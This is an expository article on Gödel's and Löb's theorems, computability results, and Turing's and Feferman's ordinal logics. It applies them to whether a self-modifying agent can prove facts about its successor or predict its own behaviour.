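# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and whether an agent can foresee the consequences of changing itself

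## The argument and the theorems it rests on (1931 to 1955)

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in January 1931. They limit what can be proved in a formal theory, which is a set of axioms and inference rules whose theorems a program can list. The first is that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic leaves some sentences of arithmetic neither proved nor refuted. The second is that no such theory can prove its own consistency. In the introduction to a 2005 book on the uses and abuses of Gödel's work, Franzén thought it safe to say that no other theorem of mathematics had interested nonmathematicians so much.

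People also apply the theorems to agents that change themselves. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach goals, usually a computer program, and it changes itself when it rewrites its own code or builds its replacement. The argument goes roughly like this. A system rich enough to describe itself cannot know everything about itself, as Gödel proved for theories of arithmetic. An agent that reasons by fixed rules is such a system, so it cannot foresee all the effects of enhancing itself, however clever it is or becomes.

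Ganguly (2025) gives a recent academic version of the argument in *Dual Computational Horizons*, modelling an agent as a reasoner, a predictor and an internal model. The agent has to forecast a chaotic environment, where small errors grow exponentially at a rate λ. If it measures the starting state with error ε and tolerates a forecast error of δ, its forecasts hold for a time of about (1/λ) log(δ/Cε), where C is a constant. Measuring a thousand times more precisely therefore extends this horizon by only about 6.9/λ. In a short proof sketch, Ganguly argues that the agent cannot in general work out the horizon for itself, because the reasoner would have to determine, for every length of time and every starting point, whether the predictor stays within the tolerated error. Ganguly compares that task to the halting problem, and adds that a consistent reasoner cannot prove its own consistency.

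To say that an agent "cannot foresee" the consequences of changing itself can mean several things. It can mean that the agent cannot predict its own behaviour, which is mainly what Ganguly concludes. It can mean that the agent cannot know its own reasoning to be sound. Grigoryan (2026), in the student lecture *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, says that one real consequence of Gödel's work is that an AI reasoning in a consistent formal system cannot prove that system consistent from within. Or it can mean that the agent cannot verify a change before making it. According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), an agent with limited resources cannot certify, from the inside, that a modified successor meets a standard of general competence on unseen tasks. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Goedel Machines*, proposed a program that rewrites its own code whenever it has proved the rewrite useful, but conceded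 that even with unlimited computing power the program would have to ignore improvements whose usefulness it could not prove.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Somebody may confidently predict how they will vote next year without knowing whether their reasons are any good. Prediction concerns what an agent will do, soundness concerns the axioms and rules it reasons with, and verification concerns a different program, the one that will run after the change. The claims also depend on different mathematics, and logicians had worked out nearly all of it by 1955.

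### Formal theories and the coding of sentences

In a formal theory T, a proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A program can check such a list line by line without interpreting the formulas. "T proves φ" means that φ has a proof in T. T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, complete if it proves one or the other for every sentence in its language, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, since a theory can prove a false sentence without ever proving that sentence's negation.

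The weakest theory that matters here is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, whose seven axioms govern adding one, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic (PA) adds induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, one for each property its language can express, but a program can recognise every one of them. ZFC, the standard axiom system of set theory, is far stronger and suffices for all ordinary mathematics.

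Gödel assigned each formula a number. Any scheme works if a program can convert a formula to its number and back. Suppose the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 2. The formula 0 = 0 is then the sequence 1, 2, 1, and its code can be 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas and gets a code in the same way. Statements about formulas and proofs thus become statements about numbers, which a theory of arithmetic deals with.

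A program can work out, for any two numbers x and y, whether x codes a proof in T of the sentence with code y. A formula of arithmetic matches this program exactly, in that Q proves each true numerical instance of the formula and refutes each false one. Replacing y with the code of a sentence φ and putting "there is a number x such that" in front gives a sentence, abbreviated □φ, that is true exactly when φ has a proof in T. If φ has a proof, then T proves □φ, because T proves the instance of the formula for that proof's code. If φ has no proof, checking 0, 1, 2 and so on will never find one, but no finite number of these checks proves that none exists.

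### The first incompleteness theorem

Rosser improved the theorem in 1936 to the following form. Suppose T is a consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, and T either contains Q or allows a translation of Q into its own language, as set theory does. Then there is a sentence in the language of T that T neither proves nor refutes.

The theorem needs each of its conditions. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it is trivially complete. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but no program can list it. Other theories can be complete because they don't contain enough arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives several examples, including the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, which Presburger showed to be complete in 1929, and Tarski's theories of the real numbers and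 of Euclidean geometry. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, describes the result to general readers as the discovery that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete. This is true of the systems in which mathematicians do most of their work, but not of every formal system.

The proof needs a sentence that refers to itself through its code. For any property A of numbers that a formula can express, there is a formula "A holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting the number x into formula number x". This formula has its own code, k. Putting k in for x gives a sentence, D, that is true exactly when A holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting k into formula number k. That sentence is D itself. T can prove that this substitution produces D, so T proves D ↔ A(code of D). Logicians call this result the diagonal lemma.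 Gödel proved the case he needed, and Rudolf Carnap proved the general one in 1934.

Let A be the property of having no proof in T. The lemma supplies the Gödel sentence G, for which T proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

People often render G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises some caution here, because the lemma guarantees only that G and the statement that G is not provable have the same truth value, not that they mean the same.

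Suppose T proves G. Then some number codes the proof, so T proves □G. But T also proves ¬□G, by the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. Suppose instead that T proves ¬G. Then T proves □G, the claim that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no number does, and T proves of each particular number that it does not. This is odd, but it is not a contradiction inside T. To exclude it, Gödel assumed more than consistency. It is enough to assume 1-consistency, which means that T proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property". Grigoryan goes straight from "T proves ¬G" to "G is provable", a step that needs the extra assumption. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency alone is enough for a different sentence, roughly "for every proof of this sentence there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code".

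Viewed from outside T, G is true if T is consistent, because G amounts to the claim that no number codes a proof of G, and none does. The condition that T is consistent is easy to overlook (the philosopher J. R. Lucas later used the inference to G's truth to argue that minds are not machines). Adding G to T as a new axiom gives G a one-line proof, but the enlarged theory has its own Gödel sentence, as does every further enlargement whose axioms a program can list.

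### The second incompleteness theorem

Gödel announced the first theorem in a discussion at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. John von Neumann was in the audience, and on 20 November he wrote to Gödel about a corollary he had found, the unprovability of consistency. Gödel had already found it and sent off his article.

The sentence Con(T) is ¬□(0 = 1), which means that no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1. The argument that a consistent T does not prove G is elementary reasoning about numbers, which T can formalise, so T proves Con(T) → G. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T), because it would then also prove G, contradicting the first theorem.

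The conditions are a little stricter than before. T must contain somewhat more arithmetic than Q. The standard proofs use a theory called primitive recursive arithmetic, which lies between Q and PA. It also matters how one writes "provable" as a formula. Rosser's trick yields an alternative definition, by which a proof counts only if no proof of the negation has a smaller code. For a consistent theory the two definitions pick out exactly the same sentences, and yet T does prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. The second theorem therefore needs a □ that behaves as provability should, and the usual test is a set of three derivability conditions:

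1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

The second condition is modus ponens, the rule for inferring "ψ" from "φ" and "if φ then ψ", applied to provability. The third is the first condition formalized as a theorem of T.

Even without the theorem, a proof of Con(T) inside T would be poor evidence that T is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so anyone who doubted T's consistency would learn nothing from such a proof.

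### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether T proves the opposite of Gödel's sentence, a sentence H, loosely "I am provable", for which T proves H ↔ □H. Georg Kreisel pointed out a year later that the answer depends on how one expresses provability. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that T does prove H for the standard □. Henkin, who was the paper's anonymous referee, suggested the more general formulation now called Löb's theorem.

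The theorem: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means that if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true. One might expect any decent theory to prove this for every φ, but by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T already proves φ. For example, let φ be "this program never deletes the file". Then T proves "if T proves that the program never deletes the file, it never does" only if T already proves that the program never deletes the file. The same difficulty arises when an agent that acts on proofs in T tries to vouch for a successor that also relies on T. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

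The derivation is short. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). T then proves each of these in turn:

1. □L → □(□L → φ), from the equivalence for L, by derivability conditions 1 and 2.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), by condition 2 again.
3. □L → □φ, because condition 3 gives □L → □□L.
4. □L → φ, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. L, because line 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence for L.
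6. □L, by condition 1 applied to line 5.
7. φ, from lines 4 and 6.

Löb remarked that the method also produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose B is true. Then its condition is met, so A is true. This shows that if B is true then A is true, which is B itself. So B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A is. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic, because the argument uses the step from "B is true" to B without restriction, while in T the corresponding step from □φ to φ is available only as the hypothesis of the theorem.

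Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is "0 = 1". T refutes 0 = 1, so T proves that □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). If T proved Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

### Three theorems about programs

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that certain questions about programs have no general method of solution. The best-known version is the halting problem: no program decides correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. (Turing's own paper dealt with machines that print digits for ever.) Suppose somebody had written such a decider, `halts`, which always returns a correct yes or no. Then one could write

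```
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True: pass
```

If the decider returns yes, `contrary` loops forever, and if it returns no, `contrary` stops at once. Either answer is wrong, so no such decider exists. The proof does not rule out deciders that sometimes give no answer or that handle only a restricted class of programs.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended this from halting to behaviour in general. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. One non-trivial property is never returning the word "delete". For any program `p`, we can write a second program that runs `p` and then returns "delete". The second program lacks the property exactly when `p` halts, so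 a test for the property would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how programs compute their results, which can be easier. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College distinguish these structural questions, such as whether a machine ever uses more than 500 cells of memory on a given input. A program can decide that one because 500 cells allow only finitely many configurations, so a machine that stays within them must either stop or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself for ever.

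In the halting example the function `contrary` mentioned itself by name, which may look like a cheat. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that it is not. A programmer may write any program as though it had its own complete text to hand, and there will be a program that behaves accordingly. The simplest example is a program that prints itself. In Python two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
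print(s % s)
```

The text occurs once as data and once as instructions, and the instructions insert the data into itself, much as the diagonal lemma puts the number k into formula number k. In its other standard form, Kleene's theorem states that every procedure for rewriting programs leaves the input-output behaviour of some program unchanged. Even a procedure that makes every program return a number one higher than it did has no effect on a program that never returns anything. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies proposed self-modifications and relies on Kleene's theorem for programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions.

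### "No proof", "no algorithm" and "unknowable"

Gödel's theorems are about what has no proof in a given theory, and a statement with no proof in one theory may have a proof in another. An example is Goodstein's theorem, which is that certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually come down to 0, though many grow enormously at first. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the idea that Gödel found truths nobody can prove as a common misunderstanding. It adds that some truths of arithmetic have no proof even in ZFC, and that to prove those, mathematicians would need axioms that they do not at present regard as unproblematic.

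Turing's and Rice's results, unlike Gödel's, show that no single algorithm can answer every question in certain infinite families. One such question is whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has integer solutions. The equation x² + y² = 2 has four, and x² + y² = 3 has none. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, showed that no program answers this question correctly for every such equation. For any single equation, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, though this doesn't help us find out which. Logicians unfortunately use "undecidable" both for a sentence that a theory neither proves nor refutes and for a family of questions that no algorithm settles.

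The two are still related. Suppose T is a sound theory that proves, for every program p, either "p halts" or "p never halts". A program could then decide the halting problem by listing the theorems of T until one of the two sentences appeared. Turing showed that no program can decide it, so every sound theory leaves some of these questions open. If p halts, a record of its run proves that it does, and even Q is strong enough to contain that proof. In every open case, therefore, the true sentence that T fails to prove is "p never halts", which is a claim about infinitely many steps. Which programs are left open depends on T, and a stronger theory may settle one of them and leave another open.

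Calling something unknowable means that no theory, observation or argument could settle it, which is a much stronger claim than that a particular theory cannot prove it. The theorems above do not establish this stronger claim for any statement. For example, a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, Con(T), but for many such theories mathematicians can prove Con(T) conclusively by means that go beyond T.

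## What a weaker theory can say about a stronger one (1936 to 1962)

The simplest self-improvement to analyse is adding an axiom. Suppose an agent accepts exactly the theorems of a theory T, and its successor accepts exactly those of T⁺, which is T plus one new axiom. Real agents can change in many other ways, but this change makes the successor strictly better at proving things. Between 1936 and 1962, logicians worked out fairly precisely what the original agent can and cannot prove about T⁺.

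### Adding Con(PA) to Peano arithmetic

Let T be PA and let the new axiom be Con(PA). By the second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA), so Con(PA) is a new theorem of T⁺. So is PA's Gödel sentence G, because PA already proves Con(PA) → G. T⁺ also settles questions that seem unrelated to consistency. Aaronson, in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, gives the example of a machine M that goes through all the proofs of a theory one by one and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. When the theory is PA, M runs forever, which T⁺ proves but PA does not.

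Whenever the successor theory T⁺ proves φ, PA already proves Con(PA) → φ, so the only difference is that T⁺ proves φ without the condition.

T⁺ is still incomplete, because a program can list its axioms and T⁺ is consistent. A contradiction in T⁺ would give a proof in PA of ¬Con(PA), and PA proves no false sentence of that kind. So T⁺ does not prove Con(T⁺), and it cannot prove that a new machine M′, which searches for contradictions in T⁺, runs for ever. T⁺ does not prove Goodstein's theorem either, because that theorem implies Con(T⁺).

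Adding Con(T) to T is safe if T is sound, but the consistency of T does not guarantee this. Aaronson mentions the "self-hating theory", PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA). It is consistent if PA is, because otherwise PA would prove its own consistency. But the theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that the theory itself is. If an agent reasoning in this theory added the statement that the theory is consistent, the result would prove everything.

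### Finite events and universal claims

If T⁺ proves a sentence, T proves that T⁺ proves it. Some number n codes the proof in T⁺, a program can check in finitely many steps that n codes such a proof, and T has enough arithmetic to carry out the same check. T proves □φ for each of its own theorems φ for the same reason.

The strength of T⁺ makes no difference, because checking a proof does not require accepting its axioms. PA can verify any proof in ZFC this way. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) derives this fact and both incompleteness theorems in the proof checker Lean. A fragment of PA with restricted induction was enough to verify the stronger theory's proofs.

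A successor may do other things besides prove theorems. If it is a program that deletes a file at step 5,000, the record of those 5,000 steps is finite and can be verified line by line in T. If the successor receives data from outside, the same can be done for each possible sequence of inputs. So T can, in principle, derive any particular event in the successor's future by tracing the program's steps, though this may take as long as waiting for the event. Deriving what the successor will prove does not mean that T proves it too. For example, PA proves that T⁺ proves Con(PA), but PA does not prove Con(PA).

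If T is consistent, it cannot prove Con(T⁺), the claim that the successor will never prove a contradiction. T proves that every proof in T is also a proof in T⁺, so that a contradiction in T would be a contradiction in T⁺. If T proved Con(T⁺), it would therefore also prove Con(T), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. T does prove every instance of the universal claim Con(T⁺), since for each particular number n it proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T⁺.

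T⁺ does not prove Con(T⁺) either, so the trouble is not that the agent is weaker than its successor.

T may prove many other universal claims. If the successor's code contains no instruction that deletes files, a short induction on the number of steps can show that it never deletes one. Incompleteness guarantees only that some true claims of this form have no proof in T. The following holds for a sound T and an X that a program can recognise when it happens.

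| Claim about the successor | If it is true, does T prove it? | If it is false, does T refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| It does X within the first n steps | Yes | Yes |
| It does X at some point | Yes | Not always |
| It never does X | Not always | Yes |
| It eventually answers every request | Not always | Not always |

The last row is the worst because running the successor may neither confirm nor refute the claim. A request that is still unanswered after a million steps may get an answer later.

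Whether an agent can "foresee all the consequences" of changing itself therefore depends on whether "all" covers only individual events or also generalisations about the successor's whole future. T can derive each event, because each is finite. If the successor surprises the agent, incompleteness is not the reason, though lack of time might be. But some true generalisations about the successor's whole future have no proof in T. This matters in practice because people who worry about self-modifying agents mostly want guarantees that begin with "never". Such proofs can be missing only if the successor's future is unlimited. If the successor will certainly stop after N steps, T can settle whether "it never does X" is true by checking each step, although N may be far too large for anybody to do so with the resources available.

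### How much an axiom shortens proofs

A new axiom can also change how easily the successor proves what T could prove already. Gödel pointed this out in 1936. Consider the sentence S:

"S has no proof in PA with fewer than a googolplex of symbols."

Suppose that PA had a proof of S with fewer than a googolplex of symbols (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). PA could then prove that this proof exists, which would refute S, so PA would be inconsistent. Hence S is true if PA is consistent. This argument assumes only Con(PA) beyond PA itself, so it can be turned into a quite short proof of S in T⁺. PA also proves S, by checking that no string of fewer than a googolplex of symbols is a proof of S. But because S is true, every proof of it in PA has at least a googolplex of symbols.

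Other large numbers work as well as a googolplex. Saitou and Noguchi use a function whose value is 16 at 2 and 2²⁵⁶ at 3, and suggest that for large arguments it yields theorems whose proofs no human could write down or read. Harvey Friedman found examples that don't refer to themselves. One is, roughly, that in any long enough sequence of finite trees whose sizes grow by at most one at each step, some tree fits inside a later one. PA proves this for one particular starting size, but the length of its shortest proof is at least a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below. There is a short proof in a theory that also has axioms about sets of numbers.

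Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved the general theorem in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* (1971). Let α be the axiom added to a theory T, and suppose that no program decides which sentences follow from T + ¬α. Then for every computable function f, there is a theorem of T whose shortest proof in T is longer than f(n), where n is the length of its shortest proof in T + α. The condition holds when T is PA and α is Con(PA), because PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent and no program decides which sentences follow from a consistent extension of PA.

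Suppose, for contradiction, that some computable f bounds the shortening. We can assume that f never decreases. For any sentence φ, T + ¬α proves φ exactly when T proves "α or φ". The sentence "α or φ" has a trivial proof in T + α, since α is an axiom, and we can compute the length n of this proof. So if T proves "α or φ", it has a proof of length at most f(n). A program could check all of the finitely many candidates and so decide what follows from T + ¬α, contrary to assumption.

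For an agent considering whether to adopt α, this means that no computable function f guarantees that a result its successor can prove in length n, and that the agent could already prove, would have taken the agent at most length f(n). Nor can the agent always tell afterwards which results it owes to the change. Carl (2014), in *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms*, showed under the same condition that no program decides, given a proof in T + α, whether T alone proves the conclusion. With such a program, one could list the proofs in T + α up to length n, keep those whose conclusions T can prove, search for a proof in T of each, and output the length of the longest. This would be a computable bound of the kind that Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski ruled out. One of Carl's corollaries is that no program can tell in general whether a theorem of set theory needs the axiom of choice.

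When two theories have the same theorems, by contrast, changing the axioms can shorten proofs a great deal, but always within a computable bound. Pakhomov and Daoud (2026) study such changes in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, which compares proof lengths under different axioms for the arithmetic of addition and for the algebra of the real numbers. Carl's procedure works here without the impossible program, because every conclusion has a proof in both systems and the search for one always succeeds. The shortening can therefore exceed every computable bound only when the agent cannot tell which of its successor's theorems it could already prove.

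The theorem concerns worst cases. It does not imply that a typical proof gets shorter, or that a short proof is easy to find.

### Turing's ordinal logics

If one new axiom leaves a gap, an agent might keep adding more. Let T₀ be PA, and let each theory Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus Con(Tₖ). None of these theories proves every true "never" claim, and neither does Tω, which has all their axioms combined. The agent can then add Con(Tω) to Tω to get Tω₊₁, and so on. The indices are ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. After all the finite numbers comes ω, then ω + 1. The essential property of ordinals is that counting down from any of them always ends after finitely many steps.

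Alan Turing studied such sequences in his Princeton doctoral thesis, published in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. His supervisor, Alonzo Church, had probably suggested the topic, according to Welch's *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*. At each stage Turing added every sentence □φ → φ, where □ means provability in the theory just reached. This reflection principle includes Con as the case where φ is 0 = 1. If a theory is sound, these sentences are true, so adding them produces another sound theory. Turing hoped to confine the non-mechanical part of mathematics to recognising ordinals, and perhaps to rank theorems by "depth", the ordinal at which each becomes provable. A later proposal ranks machines by ordinals as well.

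The difficulty arises at ω. To state Con(Tω), one needs a program that lists the infinitely many axioms of Tω, and different programs can list the same axioms. Turing showed that the choice of program affects what the next theory proves. In Aaronson's version of the argument, M is any machine that in fact runs for ever, and the following program, P, lists the axioms:

```
output the axioms of T
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...:
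    if M has halted within t steps:
        output "the theory that P lists is consistent"
    else:
        output Con(T_t)
```

P refers to itself, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows. Since M never halts, P lists exactly the axioms of Tω. If M did halt, P would list a theory that asserts its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem that theory would be inconsistent. T can prove that if M halts, P's theory is inconsistent. So if we add the axiom that P's theory is consistent, which is the step from ω to ω + 1, the resulting theory proves that M runs for ever.

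M was arbitrary, so every true claim of the form "this program never halts" has a proof at stage ω + 1, for a suitable choice of P. For example, if M searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and there is no such number, then some version of Tω₊₁ proves that there is none. But to know that P lists the intended axioms, we must already know that M never halts. If M does halt, P's theory is inconsistent and proves every statement, including the false one that M never halts. A reader of Aaronson's post pointed out that P could simply output a falsehood when M halts, and Aaronson agreed that this would work. The new axiom then amounts to little more than the claim that M never halts.

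This ruined the idea of depth, because all true claims of this form are at the same level. Welch describes Turing's results as equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to him. There is also no program that can tell which formulas are notations for ordinals. If there were, it could list all the notations, and the sum of all their ordinals would have a notation too. That notation would have to be on the list, but the sum is larger than any ordinal on the list, which is a contradiction.

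### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing conjectured that repeated reflection reaches every truth of arithmetic, including those of the "eventually answers every request" type and more complicated ones. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that this is false for Turing's reflection principle and true for a somewhat stronger one, uniform reflection:

for every x, □φ(x) → φ(x).

An agent that adds uniform reflection for T can infer "φ(n) is true for every n" from "T proves φ(n) for each number n". For example, PA proves that, for each n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. With uniform reflection, the agent can conclude that no number codes such a proof, which is Con(PA). *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains that Feferman's proof uses uniform reflection to imitate the ω-rule, an idealised rule that infers a universal claim from its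 infinitely many instances.

Feferman's original proof is notoriously hard. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a much simpler one. Let φ be any sentence of arithmetic.

First, they consider the tree of all finite stages in attempts to build a counterexample to φ. φ is true exactly when every attempt fails after finitely many stages. They then arrange the stages in a linear order L that a program can compute. L has an infinite descending sequence exactly when φ is false.

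Second, an order without infinite descent permits induction. If a property holds of an element whenever it holds of all smaller ones, it holds of every element. PA with this induction principle for L proves φ.

Third, they use Löb's theorem to show that uniform reflection, repeated along L with one extra element on top, proves the induction principle. The resulting theory therefore proves φ.

None of these steps assumes that φ is true. If φ is false, the same steps still produce a theory that proves φ, but L then has an infinite descending sequence and is not an ordinal. So an agent that wants to know whether it can trust this path has to find out whether L has such a sequence, which is equivalent to finding out whether φ is true.

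Pakhomov and colleagues also show that, for claims of the "eventually answers every request" type, the agent never needs an order longer than type ω + 1, though type ω is sometimes too short. More complicated sentences need longer orders, but Feferman had already found a single ordinal that suffices as a limit for all of arithmetic. Pakhomov and colleagues regard this as a negative result because it means that the length of the path does not measure a sentence's strength. Length does reflect strength if only natural notations for ordinals are allowed.

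So far the path has depended on φ, but Feferman also proved that there are single endless paths along which every truth of arithmetic eventually becomes provable. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic, and that Feferman himself thought these results had limited epistemic significance. Continuing as far as possible isn't enough, because Feferman and Clifford Spector showed, also in 1962, that some paths go through the notations as far as any path can and still leave unproved some true claims of the form "this program never halts".

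An agent that chooses its new axioms by a fixed program cannot follow one of the complete paths. Another program could run the agent and list every theorem that it and its successors ever prove. If the list is consistent, Gödel's first theorem applies to it, so some sentence of arithmetic remains undecided however often the agent improves itself.

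## Why an agent cannot always predict itself or a smarter agent (1950 to 2025)

A theory with enough arithmetic can derive any particular event in a program's future by tracing the program's steps. This assumes that there is time to finish the tracing and that the result does not affect what happens. Both assumptions can fail when an agent predicts itself, because it has to finish before it acts and the prediction may change the act. Philosophers have argued about the consequences since 1950, mostly out of interest in free will.

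### Popper's argument from Gödel

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of physics and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. In a two-part paper of 1950, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, the philosopher Karl Popper replaced this intelligence with a physical calculating machine that is part of the world it predicts. He argued that such a machine cannot predict everything, even if classical physics is true. Popper recalls in *Unended Quest* that he presented an outline at Princeton with Einstein and Niels Bohr in the audience, and that Einstein briefly expressed agreement.

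Two of Popper's three arguments concern information. He argued that a machine cannot completely describe its own activity of describing, and that it cannot hold an up-to-date account of itself. The other argument uses Gödel. Suppose we ask the machine now whether, at some later time, it will be able to answer the question "Is the information you have at that time consistent?" If the machine reasons in a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, it cannot prove the answer. Popper inferred that the machine cannot predict what it will be able to answer later.

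The inference is doubtful. Gödel's theorem tells us which sentences a theory does not prove, but the event to be predicted is physical, namely what the machine prints. We could build a machine that prints an error message whenever it receives a question about arithmetic, and it could easily predict that it will do so. Even without this trick, "the machine will print an answer by noon" is a claim about finitely many steps, and a theory with enough arithmetic settles every such claim. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, defends Popper, and holds that the argument is correct if Gödel's theorems are true and apply to Laplace's intelligence. The theorems are certainly true, but it is hard to see how they apply to an event with a deadline. (Takács traces the argument to the first theorem, although a question about consistency belongs to the second.)

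In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper said he had become dissatisfied with these proofs. He later argued that a predictor that tries to calculate its own future results will get them only after the event, too late for a prediction. *The Open Universe*, which Popper had largely written by 1962 but published only in 1982, has a section on the impossibility of self-prediction. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, thought it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He had rejected Laplace's argument for a simpler reason, that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the information.

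Takács reads Popper as concluding that the universe is indeterministic. In *Unended Quest*, however, Popper holds that Gödel's incompleteness theorems show a limit of our efforts to describe the world but do not prove that the world is undetermined.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Donald MacKay, who worked on communication and the brain, developed a related argument during the 1960s. Suppose Peter's brain is as mechanical as clockwork, and observers calculate, without disturbing it, that he will choose tea. They are right to believe this. But if they tell Peter, they change his brain, because learning is a physical change, and their calculation was for a brain that had not heard the prediction. MacKay concluded that Peter would not be mistaken if he refused to regard the prediction as inevitable.

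Takács replaces the observers with a computer that Peter uses himself. The laws L and the state S of his brain imply a prediction P. When Peter reads P on the screen, his brain enters a new state, which may imply a different prediction P′. Reading P′ changes his brain again. Takács concludes that Peter can never get a prediction that accounts for his having read it. This is too strong, because P′ may be the same as P, and then the prediction stays true after Peter reads it. If Peter likes tea and doesn't mind being predictable, he will read that he is going to choose tea and then choose it.

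The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that, in some cases, there must be a prediction that stays correct after it is announced. Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, and some of the candidate's supporters stay at home if victory looks likely, so that the actual share is 0.6 − 0.2p. An announcement of 60% produces 48% and is wrong, but an announcement of 50% produces 50%. Simon relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that every continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself maps some point to itself. The cosmologist Barrow correctly objected in a letter to a newspaper that the theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices. For example, if Peter always picks coffee when told he will pick tea, and tea when told he will pick coffee, no announcement comes true. A correct announcement can still exist when choices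 are discrete, as the example of the more easygoing Peter shows.

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a version in which nobody has to announce the prediction. The person who wants to defy the predictor has the same information and the same ability to calculate, and so can work out the prediction alone and then do the opposite. Scriven thought this revealed an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later that Scriven had assumed that both the predictor and the defier have time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the defier will do, which includes working through the defier's own calculation. The defier has to complete the predictor's calculation and then act on it. Either may have enough time to outdo a given opponent, but it does not follow that both can have enough time against each other.

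Speed matters in Scriven's argument only because the predictor does not announce its prediction. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red and a green light that receives a prediction of which light it will flash, and flashes the other one. Even a predictor with unlimited information, time and computing power will be wrong if the box receives its prediction before acting.

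Prediction can therefore fail because the agent defies it or because the predictor lacks time. People in the early debate often confused these two obstacles, which are easier to separate in programs.

### The contrarian program

Suppose somebody has written a function `predict` that takes any program returning 0 or 1 and always answers with a forecast of which it will be. Then one can write

```
def contrarian():
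    return 1 - predict(contrarian)
```

If `predict` answers 0, the program returns 1, and if it answers 1, the program returns 0. The forecast is wrong in either case.

Suppose `predict` simulates a program for up to 1,000 steps and returns its result, or returns 0 if the program hasn't finished by then. When `contrarian` runs, it calls `predict`, which starts to simulate a copy of `contrarian`. That copy calls its own copy of `predict`, which starts another simulation, and so on. None of these simulations finishes within the limit, so the outermost `predict` stops after 1,000 simulated steps and returns 0, and `contrarian` then returns 1.

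A predictor with a sufficiently higher limit would simulate the whole run and correctly answer 1, but it would be wrong about its own contrarian. Every predictor therefore fails on some program, but for any program that returns 0 or 1, either the predictor that always answers 0 or the one that always answers 1 is right.

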